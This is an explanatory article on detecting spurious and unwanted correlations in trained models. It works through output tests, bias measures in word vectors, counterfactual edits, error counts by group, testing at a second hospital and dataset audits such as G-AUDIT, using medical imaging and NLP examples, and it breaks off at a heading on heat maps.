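# Finding Unwanted Correlations in Trained AI Models by Inspection, and Why Size and Complexity Make It Harder

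## What an unwanted correlation is, and when a model can be read in full

An unwanted correlation is a relationship that a model has learned from its training data but that is either irrelevant to its task or unacceptable to act on. A program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays may respond to a mark that one hospital puts on its films. A program that estimates a patient's risk of dying may rate a group as safe because doctors have always given that group special care. Both programs can do well on ordinary tests, so designers have to inspect the trained model to catch the problem. They look for unwanted correlations in its outputs, in explanations of those outputs, or in its internal workings. Their success depends a good deal on the model's size. The easiest case is a model small enough for one person to read in full, and medicine has a well-documented example.

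### How a model learns from examples

A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as an image or a patient's record, and returns an output, such as a label or a probability. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) explains that the designers choose the features that describe each item and the classes it can be assigned to. They also choose the general family of functions, but a learning algorithm sets the parameters, using many labelled examples to find the values that do best on some measure of performance. In a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units, the algorithm typically compares the network's prediction for an example with the correct label, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this very many times.

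A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Designers usually train the model further. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand good answers to customers' questions. They can also train it with a reward signal, which is a score for each answer the model produces; the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. An unintended correlation can enter through any of the designers' decisions about the data source, the labels, the filters, the weight of each part of the reward and the wording of the prompt.

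No step of this procedure checks why a relationship holds. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, attribute the problem to the training objective, which only minimises error, so a model exploits any predictive cue in the data, whether or not the cue fits the intended task. A cue is the property of an input that carries the correlation, like the mark on the film. They add that optimisation favours simple signals over high-level concepts. A stamp in the corner of an X-ray is a much simpler signal than a shadow on a lung. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which of them the algorithm finds.

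A model that relies on an unwanted correlation is usually compared to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic before crowds in Germany in the early 1900s by tapping his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading his questioner's posture, which relaxed at the right number of taps. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) names such models after the horse and warns that accuracy figures are often not enough to judge how a classifier solves its problem. For example, a classifier whose training pictures nearly always show ships on water may fail to recognize a ship in a dry dock. If the test pictures also show ships on water, the test score will not reveal this.

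### Irrelevant, harmful, or merely present

The plainest kind of unwanted correlation is a spurious correlation, which predicts the answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Bell and Wang take their main example from a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who trained a pneumonia model on chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Technicians place a small metal token on the patient before taking the X-ray, and its placement differs slightly between hospitals. The model had learned to detect the token, which was informative about how common pneumonia was at each hospital but not about the patient's lungs.

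Unlike a metal token, which a radiologist can see, some cues are invisible to people. Stojnić and colleagues studied the invisible traces that image compression and camera settings leave in the pixels. In one large collection of captioned images, they found that football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, so a trace of the focal length gives some information about what a picture shows.

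*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal version of the same idea. It divides each input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part helps predict the answer even when the core part is fully known. In deployment, it adds no information beyond the core part, so a model that relies on it has learned a relationship that no longer holds.

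Some relationships hold in the training data and in new data from the same place, but are still dangerous to act on. Suppose that patients with a certain condition go straight to intensive care and survive more often than others because of it. A model trained on their records will associate the condition with low risk, and new records from the same hospital will confirm the association. The model becomes harmful when the hospital uses it to decide who needs care, because its predictions then favor withdrawing the treatment that made the risk low. The formal definition fits this case only awkwardly, since deploying the model is what breaks the relationship.

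A model can also make little or no use of a correlation in its training data. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports experiments that varied how well a surface texture predicted the label early in training. When the texture was highly predictive early on, models often failed later on images in which texture and object indicated different labels. They did better on those images when the texture had been just as visible but less predictive. This is evidence that the models relied on the texture less, not that they ignored it, and later fine-tuning on examples rich in the texture cue could quickly erase the benefit. Still, finding a correlation in the training data is not enough to show a fault in the model. If a check wrongly reports that a model relies on a cue, a designer who acts on the report may discard good data or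 a useful input unnecessarily.

Who decides which of these cases applies? Statistics alone will not do it. In statistics a spurious correlation is one that does not reflect causation, and *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, starts from that meaning too. By that standard the link between the tides and the brightness of the night is spurious, since the moon drives both. Yet, as Bell and Wang observe, a model that predicted the tides from the brightness might do fairly well. They went through 287 machine-learning papers to see what researchers actually object to when they call a correlation spurious, and only 12 papers used a causal definition. In 126 the complaint was that the correlation would not carry over to new data, in 104 that it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it was harmful, and in 53 that a human would not use it. (Some papers made more than one complaint.)

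All four of those judgements depend on what the model is for. Bell and Wang mention researchers who noticed that flowers often appear in pictures of insects and classed the flowers as spurious, because a flower is not part of an insect. That is reasonable if the task is to recognise the animal, but an ecologist who wants to know which insects to expect in a meadow might well want the flowers left in. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, also hold that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise. Their example is a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand, which has no clinical relevance to the patient's age, but which a learning algorithm treats no differently from a bone if both predict the label.

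### How to measure reliance

Reliance is the degree to which a model's output changes when someone adds, removes or alters the cue. Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a number, the spurious score, because they wanted models with known faults on which to try out explanation methods. Pick a cue and the class it points to, *c*. Take inputs that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to *c*. Add the cue to each of them. The score is the share that the model now assigns to *c*:

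spurious score = P( model(x with cue) = c | model(x) ≠ c )

A score of 0 means the cue never changes a prediction to *c*, and a score of 1 means it always does. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues they used: a text tag, a stripe pattern and a blurred background.

An invented example shows what the score adds to an ordinary test. A hospital collects 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 of which show disease. A hospital tag appears on 475 of the diseased X-rays, perhaps because one specialist ward tags its films, and on 25 of the healthy ones. A model that follows the rule "tag means disease" is right about 475 sick patients and 475 healthy ones, or 95% of the total. It also scores about 95% on a held-out test, which uses examples from the same source that the designers kept out of training,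 because tags and disease go together there just as they did in training. At a second hospital, which uses no tags, the model calls every patient healthy and misses every case. Its overall accuracy might still look respectable, because if only 5% of the second hospital's patients are ill, it is right 95% of the time.

The spurious score reveals the rule. The model labels the 500 untagged original films healthy. Pasting a tag on each switches all 500 to "disease", so the score is 1. A model that based its predictions on the lungs and ignored the tag could reach the same 95% on the same held-out test with a score of 0.

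The example also shows why training would produce an algorithm that relies on the tag. Suppose that visible signs in the lungs give the right answer for 90% of the films, and that their errors are independent of the tag's. The tag and the lungs then give different answers for about 140 films in 1,000. The tag is right for 95 of these and the lungs for 45. If the algorithm can use only the tag and the lungs, it makes the fewest mistakes by always following the tag.

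Real networks are less clear-cut than the invented rule. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025; XAI is short for explainable AI) uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In its usual form, 95% of each type of bird have the matching background, the same proportion as in the tag example. Le and colleagues trained ResNet18, a fairly small standard image network, with varying shares of mismatched pictures, then tested it on the same birds against both backgrounds. The table gives the accuracy for each combination.

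| Mismatched backgrounds in training | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 98% | 98% | 83% | 84% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% (the usual dataset) | 99% | 78% | 91% | 46% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 94% | 22% |

A network that used only the background would get every mismatched bird wrong. This one recognised 34% and 22% of them after training on no mismatched pictures, so it had also learned something about birds. The correlation raised accuracy on waterbirds on water from 83% to 94%, so a designer whose test pictures all had matching backgrounds would have concluded that the network was getting better.

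Stojnić and colleagues found the same split with an invisible cue. They gave each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its own compression setting, and varied how consistently the pictures in a class used it. Accuracy on test pictures that shared the link between class and setting rose as the link grew stronger. On the original test pictures, a strong link lowered accuracy, but a weak one did not noticeably lower it.

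The same effect causes missed diagnoses in medical images. Le and colleagues also used a set of photographs of skin lesions in which nearly half of the benign cases, and none of the malignant ones, include a coloured calibration patch. ResNet18 recognised 57% of the malignant lesions in images without a patch, but only 37% in images into which they had inserted one.

A test of this kind can also distinguish reliance on a cue from incompetence. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for robot controllers that take instructions in words. In training, each instruction appears with its own irrelevant visual cue, and ordinary tests keep the same pairs. The crossed test pairs the instruction for one task with the cue for another. The shortcut rate is the share of runs in which the controller attempts the cue's task instead of the instructed one. If the controller attempts the instructed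 task and fails, the run counts as a failure but does not add to the shortcut rate.

Each of these measurements works only if someone already suspects the cue and has a way to add or swap it.

### A pneumonia model that a doctor can read

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project across several institutions that examined whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate model, which learned rules that people could read, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

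Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than the average patient. The project needed to know asthmatics' risk before anyone had decided on their care, but the records showed their risk under aggressive care.

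The project's researchers reasoned that if the rule-based system had found this pattern, the neural networks had surely found it too. They could have fixed it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they could not find out what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received special care and so looked safe. The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler model with one weight per input. It had learned the asthma pattern as well, but anyone could find the asthma weight and change its sign.

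Two decades later Caruana and colleagues took up one of the project's datasets again, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs for each, from age and temperature to blood tests and findings on a chest X-ray. They wanted a model as readable as logistic regression and as accurate as the opaque methods. Theirs has this form:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns the value of one input into points of risk, and it can take any shape that fits the data. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs, to capture effects that neither has alone. For example, cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients. The algorithm fits the single curves first, then ranks the possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps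 the best few. With 46 inputs there are 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible pairs, of which the algorithm kept 10. The model therefore has 56 terms, 46 curves and 10 pairs, and a person can print each one as a small graph.

The model makes a prediction only by adding terms to a baseline. For example, a baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point. If it adds exactly one, the total is −1.2 and the risk is about 23%. An age of 86 adds another 0.35, which brings the risk to about 30% if the other terms contribute nothing for this patient.

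The second graph in the model is for asthma, and it shows that the new model had learned the old pattern. Points above zero mean more risk and points below zero mean less, and the value for patients with asthma is below zero. A doctor who goes through the 56 graphs will see this and recognize the error, even if she did not suspect asthma beforehand. She can then delete the term, which sets its contribution to zero, or redraw it so that asthma adds risk. Neither change disturbs the rest of the model, because each curve averages zero over the training patients and removing it does not bias the predictions. The records contain few asthmatics who went without the special care, so the amount of risk asthma should add has to come from medical knowledge.

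The same reading revealed patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape because the records listed every rate between 40 and 120 as zero, meaning "normal", so 91% of the patients had a heart rate of zero.

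Using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here. The usual measure is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. The additive model scored 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests (an opaque method that pools many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

Even in this favourable case, Caruana and colleagues caution that the curves describe correlations, which readers may mistake for causal effects. Adding or removing an input and retraining the model changes the curves of related inputs, so a doctor who deletes the asthma term may leave part of its effect in others, such as the term for wheezing. Size also limits inspection, even when each term is readable. The paper's second model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It has 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms of the same kind. Caruana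 and colleagues did not try to go through the whole model, and instead showed the six largest terms for each of three patients.

In the pneumonia model, the curves are the internals, and a patient's list of points is a complete explanation of the output. In a large neural network, a designer has to examine the outputs, explanations and internals separately. Anyone who can run the model can vary its inputs and observe its outputs. An explanation of a single prediction, such as a map of the pixels that mattered most, comes from a separate method and may be wrong about the model. The internals are long lists of unlabelled numbers, in which researchers search for internal features, patterns of activity that tend to appear together with one recognisable concept. A designer might also look at the training data and talk to the people who know how it was produced. The pneumonia model's graph showed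 that it treated asthma as protective, but only someone who knew about the intensive care unit could explain why.

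## Checking a model through its outputs

Designers can check a neural network's outputs even when, unlike the pneumonia model, it is far too large to read. They can measure which words or ideas the model treats as related, or change one property of an input and compare the answers. They can also sort the model's errors by group to see whether one group has too many.

### Word associations

A word vector is a list of numbers that a learning algorithm gives to a word, based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words with similar meanings get similar lists, so search engines and other programs can use the vectors as a rough dictionary. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

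The differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can use arithmetic to work out that man is to king as woman is to queen. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined vectors made from Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. The same arithmetic on these vectors completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", and "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse".

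A few striking examples could be flukes, so Bolukbasi and colleagues also generated analogies automatically. Their program looked for pairs of words that were fairly close in meaning and whose vectors differed in nearly the same direction as those for "she" and "he". Ten American crowd workers then judged each of 150 pairs. At least half of the workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. They rated 72 as appropriate, such as queen–king. The program would return its best-scoring pairs from any set of vectors, however weak those pairs were, so the evidence of bias is in the workers' ratings.

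Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked occupations along the line from "she" to "he", and the ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with the crowd's ratings of how stereotyped each job was. The ranking was similar (a correlation of 0.81) with vectors that a different algorithm had made from web pages, so the pattern was not limited to news articles. Counting words in the text would have given the wrong answer, because people tend to leave out what they take for granted, which makes "male nurse" a more frequent phrase than "female nurse".

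Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test. It follows the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how readily people sort certain words together. The tester picks two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as career words and family words. Each target word *w* gets a score:

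s(w) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

The tester also picks two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as men's names and women's names, and compares their scores:

effect size = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose John scores 0.06, Paul 0.02, Amy −0.02 and Joan −0.06. The men's mean is 0.04 and the women's is −0.04, a gap of 0.08. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.045, so the effect size is about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the tester divides the same names into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how many divisions give a gap at least as large. Four names allow only six divisions, so even a perfect separation would come up by chance one time in six. With eight names on each side there are 12,870 divisions, so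 a perfect separation would come up by chance only once in 12,870 times.

Caliskan and colleagues reproduced a range of human biases documented by psychologists in word vectors trained on web text. Some were harmless, like people's associations with flowers and insects. Others concerned race or gender, and some matched the actual proportions of men and women in various careers. Their test calculates an effect size the same way for each association, so its results don't distinguish the unwanted ones from the rest.

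The effect size also measures only how the two groups of names compare with each other. Adding 0.10 to all four names' scores would leave it at 1.8, although every name would then be closer to the career words than to the family words. To find out which set of words the women's names are closer to, a tester has to look at their scores directly.

Every such test starts from lists that a person wrote. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who does not think to test for caste and so misses a bias against certain Indian surnames. To address this, the paper introduces an algorithm that generates the tests from the vectors and a list of names. Crowd workers found that the biases it listed were largely consistent with human stereotypes. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) extended the original test, which covered single words,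 to networks that turn whole sentences into vectors.

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a method for removing gender bias from word vectors. It combines ten word pairs, such as she/he and daughter/son, into one "gender direction", then subtracts the part of each neutral word's vector that lies along that direction. "Nurse" ends up exactly as close to "she" as to "he", and the visible measure of bias falls to zero.

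Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the bias remained after the correction. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half female and half male, and had a standard algorithm sort the corrected vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias in 92.5% of cases, compared with 99.9% before the correction. They also trained a classifier on the corrected vectors of 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted the original gender bias of 88.9% of them, down from 98.3%. The classifier still reached 96.5% on vectors from a different method, which tries to confine gender to one number of each vector during training.

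To see why, suppose each word has only two numbers, one for gender and one for how often it appears in texts about caring for people. "Nurse" and "receptionist" might both be (0.6, 0.8), and "captain" (−0.6, −0.8). Setting the first number to zero leaves "nurse" and "receptionist" together and "captain" on the other side. The method makes "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she" but leaves it among the other words that society associates with women.

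Gonen and Goldberg chose the words with the strongest bias for these two experiments, and bias should be easier to recover from those words than from others. But they found a similar result for a general list of professions, where the correlation between a profession's original bias and the number of male-associated words among its neighbours fell only from 0.75 to 0.61. They warn that a program that screens CVs could learn to prefer men from stereotyped words alone, even if it isn't given an applicant's gender. Their experiments show that the information is available to such a program, but not that any particular program uses it.

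### Changing one property of an input

A designer can test whether a model uses a piece of information by giving it two inputs that differ only in that information. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a hypothetical search for computer science students that turns up two web pages, identical except that one student is called Mary and the other John. If the search engine uses vectors that place "John" nearer than "Mary" to computing terms, it will rank John's page higher. The spurious score is based on the same kind of comparison and measures how often pasting a tag onto an X-ray changes the diagnosis.

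Pairing the inputs makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the designers of a program that selects applicants for interview submit 200 CVs twice, once under the name John and once under the name Mary. The program invites 60 applicants under both names, rejects 100 under both, and invites 30 only as John and 10 only as Mary. If the name had no systematic effect, the 40 changed decisions should split about evenly. A split of 30 to 10 is about 3.2 standard deviations from even (20 / √40), which chance would produce less than once in 500 tries. If the designers had used 200 CVs from men and 200 different ones from women, the same invitation rates of 45% and 35% would have been only about 2.0 standard deviations apart, because differences between the applicants would have added noise.

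However, the program could pass this test and still discriminate, because changing the name leaves the rest of the CV unchanged, including the hobbies, schools and previous jobs. In the news vectors, "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. A program that had learned to mark down softball players would treat John and Mary alike if both played softball. To detect this, the designers would have to suspect that softball affected the result and change it too.

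Ordinary text poses a further difficulty because changing a word can change the right answer. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe an automated way around this. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language networks much smaller than those behind current chatbots, after training them to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high in examples that contain the word "never" as in those that do not. This odds ratio describes only the data, and a network may or may not have learned the association.

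For each suspected cue, a language model (GPT-4o) makes a small edit that removes the cue but keeps the relation between the sentences. A short program confirms that the cue is gone. A second language model from another developer, Qwen3-32B, checks that the right answer has not changed, and if it rejects the edit, the first model tries again with the feedback. For example, "The museum never opens on Mondays" follows from "The museum is closed on Mondays". Changing it to "The museum stays shut on Mondays" removes the cue "never", and the sentence still follows. If the network gave "contradiction" a probability of 0.40 before the edit and 0.25 after it, the shift is −0.15. Ravuru and Srivastava average the shifts over many such pairs. They conclude that the network uses the cue if the average probability falls by more than a small margin and a statistical test suggests that the fall is unlikely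 to be due to chance.

They applied this to ten cues that were strongly associated with an answer in the training data. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six, with the same result in each of three training runs. Neither network used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though its odds ratio of 10.01 would have put it near the top of a designer's list based only on the data.

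Film reviews were a control. Words of praise are strongly associated with positive reviews, but only because praise makes a review positive, so a check for unwanted cues should find none. BERT's predictions barely changed when the edits removed these words but kept the sentiment. None of the 13 cues that occurred often enough to test counted as one that BERT used.

In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the right answer. In the worst case, the other six would each have taken the network from certainty in one answer to certainty in another, shifting the average by 0.06, twice the margin of 0.03 that Ravuru and Srivastava used. The tiny shifts on the film reviews suggest that this did not happen there, but a result that barely exceeds the margin is still somewhat doubtful. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that an edit cannot hold every other property of a sentence fixed. When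 several cues occur in the same sentence, their program removes them together, so the measured shift is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes.

### Counting errors by group

Designers can also learn a lot from examples they already have, without editing them. A model's overall accuracy is an average, so it can hide poor performance on a particular group. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to recognise toxic comments, using a public collection that records which of eight identities, such as a religion or a gender, each comment mentions. BERT classified 92.6% of comments correctly overall. Splitting the comments by identity and by whether they were really toxic gives 16 groups, and BERT's accuracy in the worst group was only 59.0%. RoBERTa had resisted more of the cues in the sentence task, but its worst-group accuracy here was even lower, at 55.7%.

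The same thing happens in medicine. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, a review, cites a finding by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues that models trained on chest X-rays systematically missed disease in under-served patients. The review notes that such a bias can stay hidden while overall performance meets the standard. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports pronounced differences between demographic groups for a newer kind of model that handles both images and text. All five of the large datasets in that study recorded patients' age and sex, but only two recorded race, so nobody could have counted errors by race in the other three.

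A difference in accuracy between groups does not show what caused it, because some groups may be harder to classify. Ravuru and Srivastava use a more specific comparison as a first screen, before they generate any edits. They measure how often the model predicts the label associated with the cue when the cue is present but the true label contradicts it, and compare that rate with the rate for examples without the cue. A model that relies on the cue should make this mistake more often when the cue is present.

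Say that 200 sentence pairs contain "never" but are not contradictions, and the network calls 60 of them contradictions, or 30%. Among 1,000 pairs that do not contain the word and are not contradictions either, it makes the same mistake 100 times, or 10%. The standard test first pools the two groups, which gives an error rate of 160 / 1,200, or 13.3%. If the word made no difference, the gap between the two rates would typically vary by

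√(0.133 × 0.867 × (1/200 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.026

The observed gap is 0.20, so z = 0.20 / 0.026, or about 7.6. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The same test would reveal very little with only five contrary examples. A network whose error rate rises from 10% to 30% when the input contains "never" will make exactly one mistake in five about 36% of the time. An unaffected network will make exactly one about 33% of the time, so a single mistake is almost no evidence either way. Three mistakes would be fairly convincing, because an unaffected network makes three or more less than 1% of the time. But the affected network makes three or more only 16% of the time, so a designer who waited for that result would usually miss the problem.

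Even a z of 7.6 does not prove that the cue caused the mistakes. Sentences with "never" might also be longer or more convoluted, and that might be why the network fails on them, so Ravuru and Srivastava follow the screen with edits. They also run the screen on the training examples. A network that has memorised the right answers will make few mistakes there, so the screen may understate how much the network relies on the cue with new text.

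The labels can also be flawed. The review of medical datasets describes an algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. As a result, it systematically underestimated Black patients' needs. Anyone who measured its errors against recorded costs would have been relying on the same faulty proxy.

All of these checks require defined groups of examples. Some automatic methods form groups from the examples a model gets wrong, or from clusters of examples that the network represents similarly. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the clusters are labeled with numbers, so a person still has to work out what their members have in common. In their own system, a language model reads a sample of the training examples without the labels and proposes surface patterns that might serve as cues. It writes each pattern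 as a small program that returns true or false for any text, such as one that checks whether the second sentence contains "never". The system keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.

On the toxic comments, the system selected ten patterns, six of which contained words for identities. Together they covered six of the eight identities in the collection, all but "male" and "female", although the system was not given the identity labels. A simpler method, which picks the single words most closely associated with toxicity, produced ten insults and no identities. Ravuru and Srivastava then used each list to rebalance the data and retrain the last layer of BERT. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8% with their patterns. The best of the simpler methods, which applied the same statistical filter to single words, reached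 68.2%.

A short program must be able to recognise patterns of this kind. It can count words or detect a list, but it cannot identify a topic or a tone. In one set of examples, where people had compared how precisely answers followed instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical filter. Ravuru and Srivastava say they cannot tell whether the data contained no cue or only cues that their programs cannot express.

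### Testing at another hospital

Testing on examples from a different source is another way to get contrary cases, and it does not require anyone to name the cue beforehand. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech et al., 2018), the study that found the metal tokens, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai and Indiana. In three of five comparisons, the pneumonia models did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on held-out X-rays from their training hospitals. The networks could also identify an X-ray's hospital system, and even its department, with extremely high accuracy.

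Other researchers saw larger drops during the pandemic. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) reviewed earlier work on detecting COVID-19 in CT scans and found only one study that had tested its model on an independent dataset. That model's accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16%. DeGrave and colleagues reported in 2021 that AI systems for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays relied on shortcuts instead of signs of the disease.

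Designers can see from such a drop that something is wrong, but not what. The second hospital may differ in its scanners, patients and labelling habits as well as its tokens. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, tested one possible cause, the direction in which the beam passes through the patient. Patients who are too ill to stand usually have the X-ray taken from the front, so the view is correlated with how sick someone is. They trained a model whose predictions did not depend on the view, and it did better at outside hospitals than a standard model. This is good evidence that the view was part of the problem, but they had to guess that specific cause before they could test it.

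A model can do well at a second hospital and still rely on an unwanted correlation. In two of the five comparisons in the 2018 study, performance did not drop significantly, even though the networks could recognise where the films came from. If both hospitals tag the films of their sickest patients, a model that relies on the tag will do well at both.

### Ranking the suspects in the training data

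Most of these checks require designers to know what to look for. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents a partial solution called G-AUDIT. It examines the training data before anyone trains a model, and ranks every recorded attribute by how likely it is to become a shortcut. The attributes can describe the patient, the clinic, the equipment or the year.

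An attribute is dangerous only if it helps predict the label, which Drenkow and colleagues call utility, and a model can recover it from the input, which they call detectability. If a hospital tagged its patients' paper files but not their X-rays, the tag might predict disease perfectly and still be of no use to a network given only the X-rays.

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, or how much knowing the attribute reduces the uncertainty about the label:

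utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute)

*H* is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Take the hospital tag from the earlier example, where half of the films show disease. Before looking at the tag, the uncertainty is 1 bit, as with a coin toss. Among tagged films, 95% are diseased, and among untagged films, 95% are healthy. Either way the remaining uncertainty is about 0.29 bits, so the tag's utility is about 0.71. (G-AUDIT also corrects for the number of categories, since an attribute with many possible values will match the labels better by luck.)

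To measure detectability, Drenkow and colleagues train a separate network to guess the attribute from the input, and test its guesses on examples it has not seen. But if most pictures of malignant lesions come from one year, a network could guess the year by recognising cancer. They therefore train one network on malignant cases only and another on benign cases only, so that neither can use the diagnosis to guess the attribute.

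They tried the method on a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, leaving out those with missing information. The attributes came out in this order:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
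| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Sex and skin colour rank last, although an auditor with a standard list of concerns would probably have begun with them. The original height of a picture ranks near the top, and a network could detect it even though Drenkow and colleagues had resized every picture to the same dimensions. They suggest that the size and the year are proxies for the type of camera or the clinic.

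An attribute with a utility of about 0.05 can still harm a model's performance, even though that is far below the invented tag's 0.71. Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the pictures, made it as informative as the real attributes, and trained a model on the result. When they tested the model on pictures in which the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis, the probability that it ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one fell by about 0.2. The drop should be smaller in a real clinic, because they deliberately made the mark perfectly visible and always misleading.

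A second dataset contained 5,201 passages from medical records, and the task was to recognise language that stigmatises patients. For two of the three kinds of language, the medical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex. But all the obstetrics patients in this dataset were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on the specialty could still treat those groups differently.

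*Data AUDIT* (2023), the forerunner of G-AUDIT, planted artificial marks in medical images and trained hundreds of models on them to test how well high scores predict what a trained model will do. It reports that the method reliably identified the marks that biased the models, including some that were nearly imperceptible. With real data, a high score remains a hypothesis, because a symptom of the disease would also score highly on both measures. Someone who knows the field has to decide which attributes belong on the list.

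Drenkow and colleagues also argue that their method, G-AUDIT, would have automatically caught several shortcuts that earlier researchers found by hand, such as watermarks on X-rays and the drains that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. This claim seems too strong, because G-AUDIT can rank only the attributes that somebody recorded. Few hospitals record the position of a metal token in an X-ray, though the name of the hospital might lead an auditor to it.

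### Which errors come to light

Checks on outputs work best for an error that someone can name, that occurs often, and that produces wrong answers on the test data. A bias against certain surnames can persist for years if no one thinks to test them. A cue that appears in one input out of 10,000 will appear about five times in a test set of 50,000. By the arithmetic above, five cases are too few to tell whether a model relies on the cue.

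The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records was common and easy to name, but the data agreed with it, so the model would have looked accurate for asthmatics in a count of errors by group. Someone who thought to change "asthma" from no to yes in a patient's record would have seen the predicted risk go down. In an image or a paragraph, the cue may be one that nobody has described and that no test example contradicts, so researchers have also looked for ways to find such cues in the network's weights.

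## Checking a model through explanations of single predictions

Someone who has a network's weights can calculate which parts of an input most affected the output. Researchers call the result an explanation of the prediction. It may point to a cue that nobody thought to test, without the designer having to edit inputs by hand or find data from a second hospital. One kind of explanation, a heat map, scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word. A concept test measures how strongly a class depends on an idea, such as "striped" or "wrist", that a person has defined with examples. An influence ranking lists the training examples that contributed most to the prediction.

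### Heat maps

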